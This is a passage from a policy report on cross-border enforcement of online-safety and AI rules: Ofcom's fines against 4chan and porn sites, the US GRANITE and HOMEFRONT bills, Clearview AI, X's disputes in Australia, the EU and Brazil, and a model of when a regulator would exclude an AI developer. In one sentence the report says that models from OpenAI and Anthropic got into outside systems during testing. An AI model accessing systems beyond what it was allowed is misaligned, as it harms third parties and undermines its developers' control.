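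Preston Byrne, 4chan's lawyer, describes the same decision very differently in *America Strikes Back Against Foreign Censors With The Rulli GRANITE Act* (2026), writing that Ofcom fined 4chan for refusing to expose its anonymous users and for not paying the first fine. Age checks can threaten anonymity, but Ofcom's announcement does not give the unpaid fine as a reason. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*, when Ofcom asked for payment in July, 4chan sent back an AI-generated picture of a hamster and a letter saying that 4chan had no British assets and that Ofcom would have to go to an American court.

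### What the American court decided

4chan had already sued Ofcom in the federal court in Washington in August 2025, together with the company that runs Kiwi Farms, another American forum. According to the law firm Covington (2025), they asked the court to declare the Online Safety Act unenforceable against them. They relied on the US constitutional rights to free speech, freedom from unreasonable searches and protection against self-incrimination.

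Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 because American law gives foreign governments and their agencies immunity from most lawsuits. The forums argued that Ofcom fell under an exception for commercial activity. *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026) reports that the judge disagreed because Ofcom had been regulating, which private businesses don't do. He wrote that the forums were using American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". He expressed no view on whether Ofcom had violated anyone's rights.

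The judge also discussed what would happen if Ofcom tried to collect its fines. His remarks, quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026), are not binding because he did not need them to decide the case. He thought Ofcom would probably have to collect in the United States, since the forums said they had no assets abroad. American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution, and in 1995 his court refused to enforce a British libel judgment for that reason. The judge added that American courts do not have to enforce foreign penal judgments, meaning ones that punish, even where the Constitution is not at issue.

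These remarks don't prove that Ofcom's fines are worthless in America, though Byrne thinks they do. The judge's constitutional point depended on the forums being right about their rights, and Byrne says that neither side had argued the point about penal judgments. But American courts have declined to enforce other countries' penalties since the early nineteenth century, so Ofcom would be unwise to expect them to enforce its fines.

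The rule on penal judgments matters more to AI regulators than the free-speech rule. An American court could refuse to collect a foreign fine for hiding a model's biological weapons tests, just as it could for skipping age checks, because both fines are penalties.

Ofcom therefore won the case but was no closer to collecting the money. In October its chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee that if foreign courts stood in the way, Ofcom would at some point have to accept that it could not recover a fine.

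### The bills to shield American companies

Two bills in Congress would strengthen companies in 4chan's position. Byrne proposed the idea for the first, the GRANITE Act, after Ofcom's first fine. Representative Michael Rulli introduced the bill on 27 August 2026, and there is also a Senate version. The HOMEFRONT Act followed on 8 September, according to its sponsor (Office of Rep. Warren Davidson, 2026).

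| Question | Law today | GRANITE | HOMEFRONT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an American court enforce a foreign penalty for speech? | Probably not, if the penalty violates the Constitution | No, if it enforces a "foreign censorship law" | No, if the foreign law is inconsistent with the First Amendment |
| Can the company sue the foreign regulator in America? | Usually not, because of immunity | Yes, for a declaration that the demand is unenforceable | Yes |
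| Can American agencies help the regulator? | No specific ban | No specific ban | No |
| Can the United States extradite someone for breaking the foreign law? | No specific ban | No specific ban | No |

Neither bill was law by mid-November, when Inserra (2026) argued for GRANITE in *The GRANITE Act*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Both bills will lapse when Congress's term ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first, though their sponsors could reintroduce them.

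GRANITE builds on the SPEECH Act, which Congress passed unanimously in 2010 to stop American courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that fall short of American free-speech standards. An earlier Wyoming version of GRANITE would have let companies claim $1 million or more from a regulator. It passed the state's lower house by 46 votes to 12 and then stalled. The R Street Institute, which supports the federal bill, prefers it partly because it offers no damages and so creates no financial incentive to sue.

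If GRANITE had been in force, 4chan could have sued Ofcom despite the regulator's immunity, and the judge would have had to decide the free-speech question. GRANITE would have made less difference to the fines, which American courts would probably refuse to collect anyway. Byrne expects its main effect to be making companies more willing to refuse Ofcom's demands. Ofcom had sent 197 information notices to American addresses by April 2026, and he counts four public refusals, all by his own clients. He concludes that Ofcom intimidated the rest. But some companies may have found the questions reasonable, or cheaper to answer than to fight, and his count would miss any company that refused in private.

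### American support for X

The US government also announced in September 2026 that it would join X's attempt in the EU's own courts to overturn a €120 million fine under the Digital Services Act, as Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports.

American support may have little legal effect. A government outside the EU must show an interest in the result to intervene, and in 2017 the EU's General Court refused an American request to support Apple in its appeal over Irish taxes. An intervener can only support one side's case, and the judges still have to apply EU law. The political effect could be larger, because a regulator that escalates against an American developer must now expect a dispute with the American government as well.

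The X case is also a poor example of censorship. The fine concerned transparency, including researchers' access to data. Even NetChoice, an American industry group that supports GRANITE, accepts that the violations "weren't really about 'content' in the traditional sense". An AI regulator that asks for safety documents should still expect accusations of censorship.

### How regulators reply

Ofcom maintains that it regulates only the service people in Britain receive. As Wilkins notes, Ofcom says the Act does not require platforms to restrict what people see in other countries. 4chan could check the ages of British visitors and show Americans what it shows them now.

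Other product laws work the same way. A Detroit carmaker that sells cars in Britain has to meet British safety standards, even if the same car is legal in Michigan. Critics answer that the carmaker ships its cars to Britain, whereas a website only responds to requests. This objection is fair for a hobbyist's site that a few British people happen to find, but much weaker for 4chan, which advertised the size of its British audience. It is weaker still for an AI developer that takes payments from British cards and signs contracts with British hospitals.

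Regulators also say that companies choose which markets to enter. ITIF describes the same option when it refers to companies limiting their operations in a market, but it disagrees with the regulators about whether companies make that choice freely. 4chan would lose about 7% of its visitors by blocking Britain. The developer in the earlier example would lose a fifth of its sales by leaving the EU, which would be painful, but those sales are also the EU's reason for regulating it.

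The trade objection depends on how a regulator treats its own companies. The AI Act places the same duties on Mistral AI, which is French, as on OpenAI, and bases both companies' fines on worldwide turnover. If the AI Office fined American developers for withholding documents but let Mistral withhold them, it would deserve the accusation of protectionism. It could weaken that accusation by publishing how often it sends requests to European and foreign developers, and how it responds when developers in each group refuse.

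Byrne calls a British block on 4chan censorship of the British people, but he accepts that Britain has "the sovereign right to do that" and says a block would be worth it for his client. He objects to the demands and fines that Ofcom sends to the United States. If regulators accepted this view, they would lose the lighter sanctions and keep only the heaviest one. A dispute over a missing document would then go straight to market exclusion, which would be worse for most companies and their users.

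### When a company blocks local users

4chan refused to block British visitors, but other sites have done so. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that four of the sites that had not paid Ofcom's fines had blocked British visitors by October 2026. British law largely accepts blocking as a response, so Ofcom could not take the suicide forum to court once the forum's block worked.

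That seems a reasonable rule for online content. A working block protects the people the regulator is responsible for and lets the company keep serving everyone else. Some visitors will get around it by using a virtual private network to disguise their location, but a company that takes sensible precautions should not have to answer for every one of them. The fine for past conduct should stand, because otherwise a company could break the law until someone noticed and then leave without paying.

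Blocking European users is less reliable for an AI model. A developer may block them from its chatbot and still sell access to an American company that builds the model into software for European offices. If the developer has published the model's weights, it can't stop Europeans from running the model themselves. A regulator could reasonably accept a block only if the developer also forbids its business customers from offering the model in the EU and checks that they comply.

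### When the danger is physical or digital

Blocking local users can limit a country's exposure to harmful content, but it does not stop cyberattacks from abroad. If a developer blocked everyone in the EU, someone elsewhere could still use its model to shut down the computers of a hospital in Lyon. An attack may not even involve a user. Inforrm's *Law and Media Round Up* (2026) of 5 October mentions incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside systems while their developers were testing them. Blocking a country's customers would not have prevented those incidents.

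So the claim that a company has no further obligations once it has blocked local users fails for this kind of danger. But the regulators' reply also has a problem, because if their authority comes from the service local people receive, they have none over a developer that has truly left. To act against that developer, a regulator would have to claim power over conduct abroad because of the damage at home, which is a broader claim than Ofcom has made against 4chan.

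Governments have made legal claims over harm caused from abroad before. Since 1945, American courts have applied competition law to foreign companies whose agreements abroad raise prices in the United States. In the Trail Smelter case, fumes from a Canadian metal works damaged farms in Washington State, and an international tribunal ruled in 1941 that no country may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another. The tribunal could rule because Canada and the United States had agreed to arbitrate. An AI regulator would need similar cooperation from the developer's home government.

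The free-speech objection also loses much of its force, though American law is unsettled. GRANITE would cover foreign laws that restrict expression, target its content or compel disclosures that would chill it, but only if they would conflict with the First Amendment. Byrne says "expression" includes developing AI models. To use the bill against a request for safety tests, a developer would have to show both that the request chills expression and that the American government could not constitutionally make the same demand.

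American courts have not settled whether a model's output is speech. Huq (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Can Its Developer Claim Freedom of Expression?*, discusses a lawsuit against Character.AI by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after becoming attached to one of its chatbots. In May 2025 the court let the company rely on its users' right to receive information, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared chatbots to video games and social media without explaining why words that a language model strings together count as speech.

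Even if a program counts as speech, a regulator may be able to restrict what it does. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted the program's function. A rule against releasing a model that can break into hospital computers looks similar, but the free-speech objection still largely holds against a rule about a chatbot's political opinions. The self-incrimination argument is weak in either case, because American law does not give companies a right against self-incrimination.

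A regulator can use this distinction by keeping safety cases separate from disputes about content. If one decision combined missing biological weapons tests with complaints about a chatbot's opinions, the developer could present the whole case as censorship. HOMEFRONT would forbid American agencies from cooperating with foreign censorship investigations, but a request about weapons tests alone should fall outside it. American cooperation on such a request could achieve more than a fine. The US Commerce Department's export order led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide, and no European regulator could count on getting that result from a developer with no European business.

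### When the developer has local offices

Unlike 4chan, most large AI developers have staff, bank accounts and customers in the countries that regulate them, so the shield bills would do little for them there. Byrne acknowledges that global companies with employees or data centres abroad would have to consider giving those up to benefit fully from GRANITE. Alexandersson (2026), in *GRANITE ACT*, likewise notes that regulators could still enforce decisions inside the EU against the large platforms' European subsidiaries, many of which are in Ireland.

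Companies with a local business also tend to fight in the local courts. Inforrm's *Law and Media Round Up* (2026) of 2 November reports that Meta, X and TikTok lost their London challenge to Ofcom's information requests on 30 October 2026. The case concerned the same Act that 4chan disputes from America. A company that hires staff and signs contracts under a country's law can hardly object that its regulators are foreign, and it has a fair way to contest their demands.

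But this also means regulators can press hardest on companies that have invested locally, while a company with no local assets to seize can ignore them. A developer that expects a dispute with regulators has a reason to close its local office and serve the country from abroad. The AI Act requires foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, which gives the AI Office a contact but not necessarily assets from which to collect a fine. Lawmakers could require every large developer to deposit money against future fines before it sells a model. The requirement would have to cover local companies too, because a deposit that only foreign companies paid would be the kind of trade barrier the critics describe.

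## Whether fines move a developer that refuses to comply

Ofcom has collected less than 2% of the money it has fined online services, yet most of the companies it fined have obeyed or stopped serving British users. A company that doesn't pay its fine may therefore still change its conduct. The AI Office had not fined any developer by early December 2026, so the best evidence comes from pornography sites, the social network X and Clearview AI, an American company that sells facial recognition software.

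### What happened after Ofcom's fines

Griffiths told a House of Lords committee that by 6 October 2026 Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million. Only two providers had paid, a total of £135,000. Ofcom has since imposed more fines. Ferguson (2026) reported the latest round on 30 November in *Ofcom issues a further £875,000 of fines to four porn companies*.

One of the two payers was Itai Tech, which ran a "nudification" site where customers could use AI to turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. It is the closest to an AI developer of the companies Ofcom is known to have fined. Ofcom (2025) fined it £50,000 for having no age checks, and Hoddinott and Storey, in *Adult sites brazenly 'ignore' Ofcom fines*, report a further £5,000 fine for failing to answer an information request. Itai Tech paid both and blocked British visitors. The other payment must have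 been £80,000. McGrady (2026), in *FTVGirls Owner Fined £80,000 by Ofcom for AV Failures*, describes a fine of that amount, so the owner of FTVGirls is probably the second payer.

In 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan and the file-sharing site im.ge £20,000 each for ignoring information requests. Both fines were small by Ofcom's standards, but neither site had paid a year later.

Most of Ofcom's fines concern age checks, which British law has required of pornography sites since July 2025. The table shows how seven companies responded.

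| Company | Total fine | Date of fine | What it did about age checks | Paid by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itai Tech | £55,000 | November 2025 | Blocked British visitors | Yes |
| AVS Group | £1.05 million | December 2025 | Added them within two weeks of the fine | No |
| Kick Online Entertainment | £800,000 | February 2026 | Added them before the fine | No |
| 8579 LLC | £1.4 million | February 2026 | Still had none on at least one site at the time of the fine | No |
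| Youngtek Solutions | £600,000 | May 2026 | Added them before the fine | No |
| Provider of Fapello | £630,000 | July 2026 | Blocked British visitors | No |
| A porn provider | £730,000 | September 2026 | Added them by the day of the fine | No |

Of the nine companies, including the suicide forum and 4chan, four added age checks, three blocked British visitors, and two (8579 LLC and 4chan) were still in breach when Ofcom fined them. The number that blocked British visitors is probably higher, because Tsai quotes a count of four by October among the companies that had not paid.

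### Whether the fines caused the change

Some of these companies complied long before Ofcom fined them. Ofcom (2026) found that Youngtek's breach ended on 22 September 2025, eight months before the fine. An investigation or the prospect of a fine may have led Youngtek to comply, but the fine itself came too late to have done so.

Companies usually have warning of a fine. Ofcom opened its case against 8579 LLC on 31 July 2025, sent a provisional finding on 19 November and imposed the fine on 23 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications fined 8579 LLC*. A company on that timetable has about three months after the provisional finding to reduce its fine by complying. *Ofcom steps up Online Safety Act enforcement* (Antoniou, 2026) attributes Kick's lower fine partly to the age checks it added, although 8579 LLC also had more sites in breach. The provider that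 Ofcom (2026) fined £730,000 in September had age checks in place by the day of the announcement, more than a year after the duty began, so it may have waited until a penalty looked certain.

The AVS case is the best evidence that a fine can work. Ofcom fined AVS on 4 December 2025 and gave it 72 hours to add age checks, after which it would owe £1,000 a day. On 17 December, Ofcom announced in *Enforcing the Online Safety Act* (2025) that AVS had added the checks to every site under investigation. But MLex's *Porn company AVS fails to pay UK online safety fine* (2026) reports that AVS paid neither the fine nor daily penalties of £8,000 and £18,000.

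At £1,000 a day, the £8,000 penalty means that AVS's age checks were about eight days late. The £18,000 penalty for ignoring Ofcom's questions was the maximum, £300 a day for 60 days. AVS apparently fixed the breach that any visitor could see but left the questions unanswered for at least two months.

AI regulators' hardest disputes are likely to be over information, but Ofcom has fined companies much less for withholding information than for missing age checks. Ofcom (2026) fined 8579 LLC £1.35 million for missing age checks and £50,000 for not answering an information request. For Fapello, the fines were £600,000 and £30,000 (Ofcom, 2026). These proportions may be reasonable when anyone can see the main breach on a website, but if the AI Office followed them, developers would have a reason to hide bad test results.

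Other services changed without being fined. SCL's *Ofcom issues update on Online Safety Act investigations* describes two file-sharing services, 1Fichier and Gofile, that began using software to detect known images of child sexual abuse after Ofcom raised concerns. Ofcom then took no further action against them. Ofcom's *UK children protected from more high-risk sites* (August 2026) describes similar results with sites hosting material harmful to children. Nine of these twelve sites changed without being fined. *Seven harmful-content sites block UK access following Ofcom scrutiny* (Howse, 2026) reports that seven blocked UK access, two introduced age checks, and the other three received warning letters because they had not engaged with Ofcom.

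Ofcom mainly fines companies that have already ignored its letters, so the fined group was more resistant from the start. The sites that gave in early also knew that Ofcom could fine them heavily if they refused. The difference in compliance between the two groups therefore doesn't show that letters work better than fines.

Ofcom's leaders say they judge fines by what companies do afterwards. Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, told MPs on 20 October that the aim was "genuinely changing behaviours" (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *The work of Ofcom*, 2026). He said that X had changed and that Meta was engaging with Ofcom, although it had sued the regulator three times. That month Ofcom received X's first quarterly report on how it handles users' reports of hate and terror content. Most of Ofcom's early fines were against small services, so if X has changed, a British fine was probably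 not the reason.

Even full compliance may achieve less than the regulator hoped. In November the chair of the Lords committee cited Ofcom's finding that children's exposure to harmful content had not changed significantly nine months after the child-safety duties began (Communications and Digital Committee, *The Online Safety Act*, 2026). Age checks on the sites Ofcom fined may still have helped without changing overall exposure much, since children see harmful material in many other places. Similarly, an AI regulator could collect every document the law required without the models becoming any safer.

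### Why assets in the country matter

If a developer refuses to pay a fine, the regulator has to collect it. Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* (2026) explains how Ofcom does this. The company has at least 28 days to pay. If it does not, and it has assets in Britain, Ofcom asks a British court to confirm the debt, and bailiffs can then seize and sell the company's property.

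If a company has no British assets, Ofcom has to find its owners and property abroad, often with the help of foreign police and private investigators. Some companies make this difficult by registering in places where they have to disclose very little. Ofcom then needs someone to serve with legal papers and a foreign court that will recognise the British judgment. The search could easily cost more than a £20,000 fine would bring in.

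So far Ofcom has mostly fined the companies that are hardest to collect from. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) counts nine companies fined by the end of June that were based abroad or did not say where they were based. They owed a total of £6.1 million, excluding daily penalties. Griffiths expects larger firms to be more likely to pay, partly because they usually have British assets. This prediction is sensible, but Ofcom has had little chance to test it.

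### The Australian penalty against X

In Australia, X spent years in court over a breach that lasted 38 days. The case resembles a dispute over AI safety tests because the regulator asked what the company was doing about a serious danger and received an incomplete answer.

On 22 February 2023 the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, sent Twitter, Inc. a notice with 31 questions about child sexual abuse material on its service, with answers due on 29 March. On 15 March Twitter, Inc. merged into X Corp., another of Elon Musk's companies, and ceased to exist. X answered on the due date but left some questions blank and answered others only in part. The Commissioner wrote on 6 April to point out the gaps, and X filled them on 5 May.

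X later argued that it was never obliged to answer, because the notice was addressed to a company that no longer existed. The Federal Court rejected this argument in October 2024. eSafety's *Full Federal Court rejects X Corp. appeal* reports that three appeal judges also rejected it and ordered X to pay the Commissioner's costs. If X had won, any company could have escaped a notice by reorganising before the deadline. AI developers reorganise often enough for this to matter. Musk, for example, merged X with his AI company, xAI, in 2025.

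X then admitted the breach and agreed a penalty with the Commissioner. On 21 May 2026 the Federal Court ordered X to pay A$650,000 within 45 days, plus A$100,000 towards the Commissioner's legal costs (Wheelahan, 2026, *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)*). The maximum penalty was A$687,500.

An Australian judge does not have to accept an agreed penalty, so Wheelahan had to explain why this one was appropriate. It counted in X's favour that the breach was short, the notice was the first of its kind that Twitter had received, and answering it took a lot of work. The settlement also saved the court a long argument about how much X could have answered, and accepting it would encourage other companies to settle. But X was a large company, and Wheelahan wanted the penalty to be a real deterrent and "not simply a cost of doing business".

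A penalty of A$650,000 seems unlikely to deter a company of that size. The developer in the earlier examples, with a turnover of €10 billion, would take in that much in about twenty minutes. The judge could not have set a much higher penalty, since this one was already 95% of the maximum.

X may even have gained by fighting, if its own legal fees are left out. In October 2023 the Commissioner had given it the chance to settle the matter by paying A$610,500. X went to court instead and ended up owing A$750,000 about two and a half years later. If X valued each year's money at 80% of the year before, as in Scholz's game, the later sum was worth

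A$750,000 × 0.8^2.5 ≈ A$430,000

in 2023. X's lawyers surely cost more than the difference, so money alone does not explain why it fought. It may have cared more about the principle, or about discouraging future notices.

X supplied the missing answers a month after the Commissioner's letter and five months before anyone asked it to pay a penalty, so the penalty did not produce them. The later litigation led to a ruling that a merger does not cancel a notice, and the Commissioner can use that ruling against other companies.

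### The EU's fine and X's action plan

In December 2025, two years into its investigation, the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. The Commission found that X had broken the law by letting anyone buy a blue checkmark that looked like proof of identity, keeping an inadequate public record of its advertisements, and not giving researchers access to public data.

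X appealed in February 2026, but it also proposed changes, which the Commission accepted on 15 July, according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). X had already relabelled its "verified" users as "premium". It also promised researchers better access, including to information about advertisements. It has six months to carry out the plan, which an independent auditor will check. By the summer, X had formally agreed to comply on these points, though its appeal continues.

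The fine alone doesn't explain this well. Once the Commission had imposed it, X owed €120 million whether or not it changed anything. A past fine affects later conduct only if the company expects another one.

The decision also contained deadlines. X had 60 working days to say what it would do about the checkmarks and 90 to submit a plan for the other two breaches. If it failed to comply, the Commission could impose a periodic penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Suppose the Commission counted only X's own sales, and these were €2.5 billion a year. The most it could charge would be

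5% × €2.5 billion ÷ 365 ≈ €342,000 a day

At that rate, the payments would take almost a year to equal the original fine. The pressure is moderate, but X could avoid the payments entirely by submitting an acceptable plan.

X had other reasons to cooperate. Relabelling a checkmark is a minor change, and neither of the other two changes threatened its main business. The Commission was also still investigating X over illegal content and over Grok, which gave X reason not to defy it openly before those decisions. The most plausible explanation is a combination of the deadlines, the threat of daily payments and the ease of obeying, but only X knows how much each mattered. Its plan is also still mainly a promise, since the six months do not end until January 2027.

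The AI Office cannot charge daily payments over general-purpose models, which is a problem if those payments did matter. The AI Act also does not require a fined developer to submit a plan for ending the breach. The AI Office could set deadlines for measures it requires under Article 93, but a developer that missed them would face only another slow fining procedure.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI is an example of an AI developer that has simply ignored European fines. It copied billions of photographs from websites to build a search engine for faces, which it sells mainly to American police. European data protection authorities decided that it had no legal right to collect Europeans' faces. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not obeyed an order to stop and delete the data, and the Netherlands imposed €30.5 million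 in 2024. The total is

€20m + €20m + €20m + €5.2m + €30.5m = €95.7 million

Clearview had apparently paid none of this by October 2025. It says that it has no office and no customers in the EU, and that EU law therefore does not apply to it.

The authorities then tried other kinds of pressure. France's additional €5.2 million came from a daily penalty of €100,000, which worked no better than the first fine. The Dutch authority threatened Clearview with up to €5.1 million more if it continued to defy the regulator. It also warned Dutch organisations that using Clearview was illegal, and said it would look into making the company's directors personally liable. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, who could be arrested if they travelled to Europe.

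Britain's data protection regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal cancelled the fine in 2023, ruling that the regulator had no power to impose it because Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies. In October 2025 a higher tribunal ruled that British law applied and sent the case back to the first tribunal.

Authorities found it easier to penalize Clearview's customers. In 2021 the Swedish data protection authority fined the country's police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, for using the software. A police force can't avoid a fine by moving abroad or hiding its money. But once Clearview had no European customers left, regulators could no longer penalize it by excluding it from the European market, and the company could keep collecting images of Europeans' faces while operating from the United States.

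American courts had more influence. In 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit in Illinois by agreeing to stop selling its face database to most private companies in the United States. The settlement left its police business largely intact, so Clearview may not have given up much. Still, it negotiated with people who could take it to court at home, while ignoring fines from foreign authorities that could not make it pay.

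### What predicts payment, and what predicts compliance

The best predictor of payment is probably whether the regulator can reach the company's money. Clearview and most of the porn companies had few or no assets in the countries that fined them, and they did not pay. X has European and Australian businesses, and it fought its penalties in the local courts instead of ignoring them. A company that appeals an EU fine normally has to pay it or provide a bank guarantee during the appeal, so an appeal does not have to delay collection. Itai Tech is an exception because it paid despite having no obvious assets to seize. It may have wanted to end the matter cheaply.

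A regulator can sometimes change a company's conduct even if it cannot collect a fine. AVS, for example, added age checks without paying. The companies that changed had usually broken a rule whose violation was easy to spot, and they could comply without giving up their main business. A site that did not want to check ages could also leave Britain and lose only its British visitors. Compliance would have done more harm to Clearview's business. Its product depends on having as many faces as possible, so deleting the European ones would have made it less useful to customers.

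A daily or weekly penalty also loses its effect if the company knows the total is capped and can easily afford it. In January 2022 the Dutch competition authority began charging Apple €5 million a week for not letting dating apps offer other ways to pay. It capped the total at €50 million, little more than an hour of Apple's worldwide sales. Apple offered a series of changes that the authority rejected, and reached the cap after ten weeks. Apple satisfied the authority only in June, while the authority was preparing another round of penalties.

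The largest frontier developers are much more like Apple and X than like AVS. They have assets in Europe, so a European regulator could probably collect a fine once the appeals were over. They would lose much more by leaving the market than a porn site loses by blocking Britain. They also want contracts with banks and governments, which a record of unpaid fines would put at risk.

Whether a fine would make a developer comply depends on the duty. Few developers would pay hundreds of millions of euros to avoid handing over a routine document. They would probably hand it over after a letter, as X did in Australia. The harder case is a developer whose tests show that its model is too dangerous to sell. It could lose the model if it handed over the results, and outsiders would not see the breach if it didn't. Fines have worked worst in these conditions, and a developer with billions in the bank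 could pay the maximum and still withhold the results.

Some developers have less to lose in Europe. A foreign laboratory that publishes its models' weights and has no European office or customers would be in much the same position as Clearview, and would probably not pay a fine. The regulator would do better to approach the European companies that host the model or build it into their products, since it can inspect them and collect fines from them. That would reduce the model's use in Europe, but it would not make the laboratory test its next model.

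## Whether a regulator would really exclude a developer

A developer that can afford the largest fine and still withhold its test results may respond only to the threat of losing a market. That threat works only if it is credible, meaning the developer expects the regulator to carry it out because the benefits would outweigh the harm. In many disputes over safety duties, excluding the developer would harm the regulator's own country more than the breach does.

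### Two conditions

The developer gives in if

q × V > C

Here q is the chance of exclusion as the developer sees it, V is the profit it would lose if excluded, and C is the cost of complying. The regulator carries out the exclusion if

H > L + R

H is the harm that exclusion would prevent, L is the loss to the country's own users, and R is the damage from any retaliation, such as a tariff from the developer's home government. A developer that can estimate H, L and R will use them to judge q.

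The developer in the earlier example has a turnover of €10 billion, including €2 billion from a large market such as the EU. Suppose it makes €600 million a year in profit there, and a small market is one-twentieth the size. Complying would cost it €60 million in extra safety work and a later release, whichever country requires it. The regulator can exclude the developer fully, or let existing customers keep the current model while barring new customers and new models. The table gives invented but plausible results for one year, in millions of euros.

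| | Large market, full exclusion | Large market, partial exclusion | Small market, full exclusion | Small market, partial exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's lost profit (V) | 600 | 150 | 30 | 7.5 |
| Chance of exclusion needed to make it comply | Above 10% | Above 40% | Even certainty is not enough | Even certainty is not enough |
| Harm prevented (H) | 300 | 200 | 15 | 10 |
| Loss to users (L) | 400 | 40 | 20 | 2 |
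| Retaliation (R) | 100 | 60 | 5 | 3 |
| Would the regulator act? | No | Yes | No | Yes |

In the large market, the developer would comply if it saw much more than a 10% chance of full exclusion. But the regulator would be giving up €500 million to prevent €300 million of harm, and a developer that makes the same calculation will put the chance near zero. Partial exclusion takes only a quarter as much profit from the developer, but it works better because the regulator would gain by using it, so the developer can expect the regulator to use it.

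The small country's regulator would also be willing to use partial exclusion, but the developer would ignore it, because even a full year's exclusion would cost it only half as much as complying. A small country does better when it asks for something that costs the developer little. For example, a 4% chance of full exclusion would be enough to get the developer to switch off one feature for local users, if doing so cost it €1 million.

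The table is based on the assumption that retaliation shrinks with the size of the market, which favors small countries. If the developer's government threatened the small country with the same €60 million in tariffs as the large one, its regulator would drop even the partial exclusion.

Regulators also have reasons to act that the table leaves out. A regulator might exclude a developer, even if it loses by doing so, to make other developers believe its next threat. A court might exclude a company for openly defying its orders, which is roughly what happened in Brazil.

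### Five exclusions since 2023

| Service and country | Date of order | Access restored | Days | Main legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | 30 March 2023 | 28 April 2023 | 29 | EU data protection law |
| X, Brazil | 30 August 2024 | 8 October 2024 | 39 | Duty to have a local representative, and disobedience of court orders |
| DeepSeek, Italy | 30 January 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | EU data protection law |
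| Grok, Indonesia | 10 January 2026 | From 1 February 2026, on conditions | 22 | Rules for registered online services |
| Grok, Malaysia | 11 January 2026 | 23 January 2026 | 12 | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 |

X's suspension in Brazil is the clearest case of exclusion overcoming open resistance. X had refused Supreme Court orders to block certain accounts and lacked the legal representative that Brazilian law requires of foreign companies. Agência Brasil's *Supreme Court upholds suspension of X in Brazil* (2024) reports that a panel of judges backed the suspension on 2 September, and that several stressed X's repeated disobedience and Brazil's sovereignty. About 20 million users lost access. According to Fortune (2024), X could return once it had blocked the accounts, paid its fines and named a representative.

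X did not comply at once. In September, an update to its app let Brazilians back onto the platform, and the court fined it 5 million reais (about $900,000) a day, according to JURIST's *X must pay fines to resume activities in Brazil* (2024). The court had also frozen the Brazilian bank accounts of X and of Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet business. The court had 18.35 million reais transferred from those accounts to the treasury, according to JURIST's *Brazil justice unblocks X and Starlink bank accounts* (2024). X then met all three demands, but it sent its payment to the wrong bank account, which delayed its return by a few days.

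The suspension may not have been enough on its own, since the court was also seizing money and charging daily fines. X also had a lot to lose in Brazil, and complying required little of it. Global Voices' *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts suspension of X after Musk backs down* (2024) quotes the anthropologist David Nemer as saying that Brazil generates the second-largest amount of data on the platform. It also notes that X had already blocked accounts for other governments, including Turkey's. An AI developer that had to delay its best model would give up much more by complying.

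After a leak of ChatGPT users' conversations and payment details, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked Italian users itself and offered to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023) then set out what OpenAI had to do by 30 April. OpenAI told people more about how it used their data, let Europeans object to its use for training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. The Garante reinstated ChatGPT because of this cooperation, as Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* explains.

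OpenAI was not a resisting developer in that dispute, but the aftermath shows why a regulator should require anything important to be done before a developer returns. One of the Garante's conditions was an information campaign in the Italian media, due in mid-May, after ChatGPT had returned. The Garante later decided that OpenAI had failed to run it, and in November 2024 fined the company €15 million, partly for that failure. The Court of Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 without ruling on whether OpenAI had broken the law. By then OpenAI had a recognised base in Ireland, so the case belonged to the Irish regulator, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026). The Garante got most of what it had required before ChatGPT's return within a month, but three years later it was still arguing about what it had allowed OpenAI to do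 afterwards.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, refused outright. Its owners told the Garante that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante (2025) called this reply "entirely unsatisfactory" and ordered them the same day to stop processing Italians' data. D'Ottavio treats the order as final in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*, but according to datenschutz notizen it lasts until the authority finishes investigating.

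DeepSeek complied only in part. Longo reported in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that the app left Italian app stores, but people who had already installed it could still use it, and the website still worked. ECC-Net Italia, a consumer advice centre, says that the service returned after DeepSeek took corrective measures and made commitments on data protection. The Garante does not appear to have announced this.

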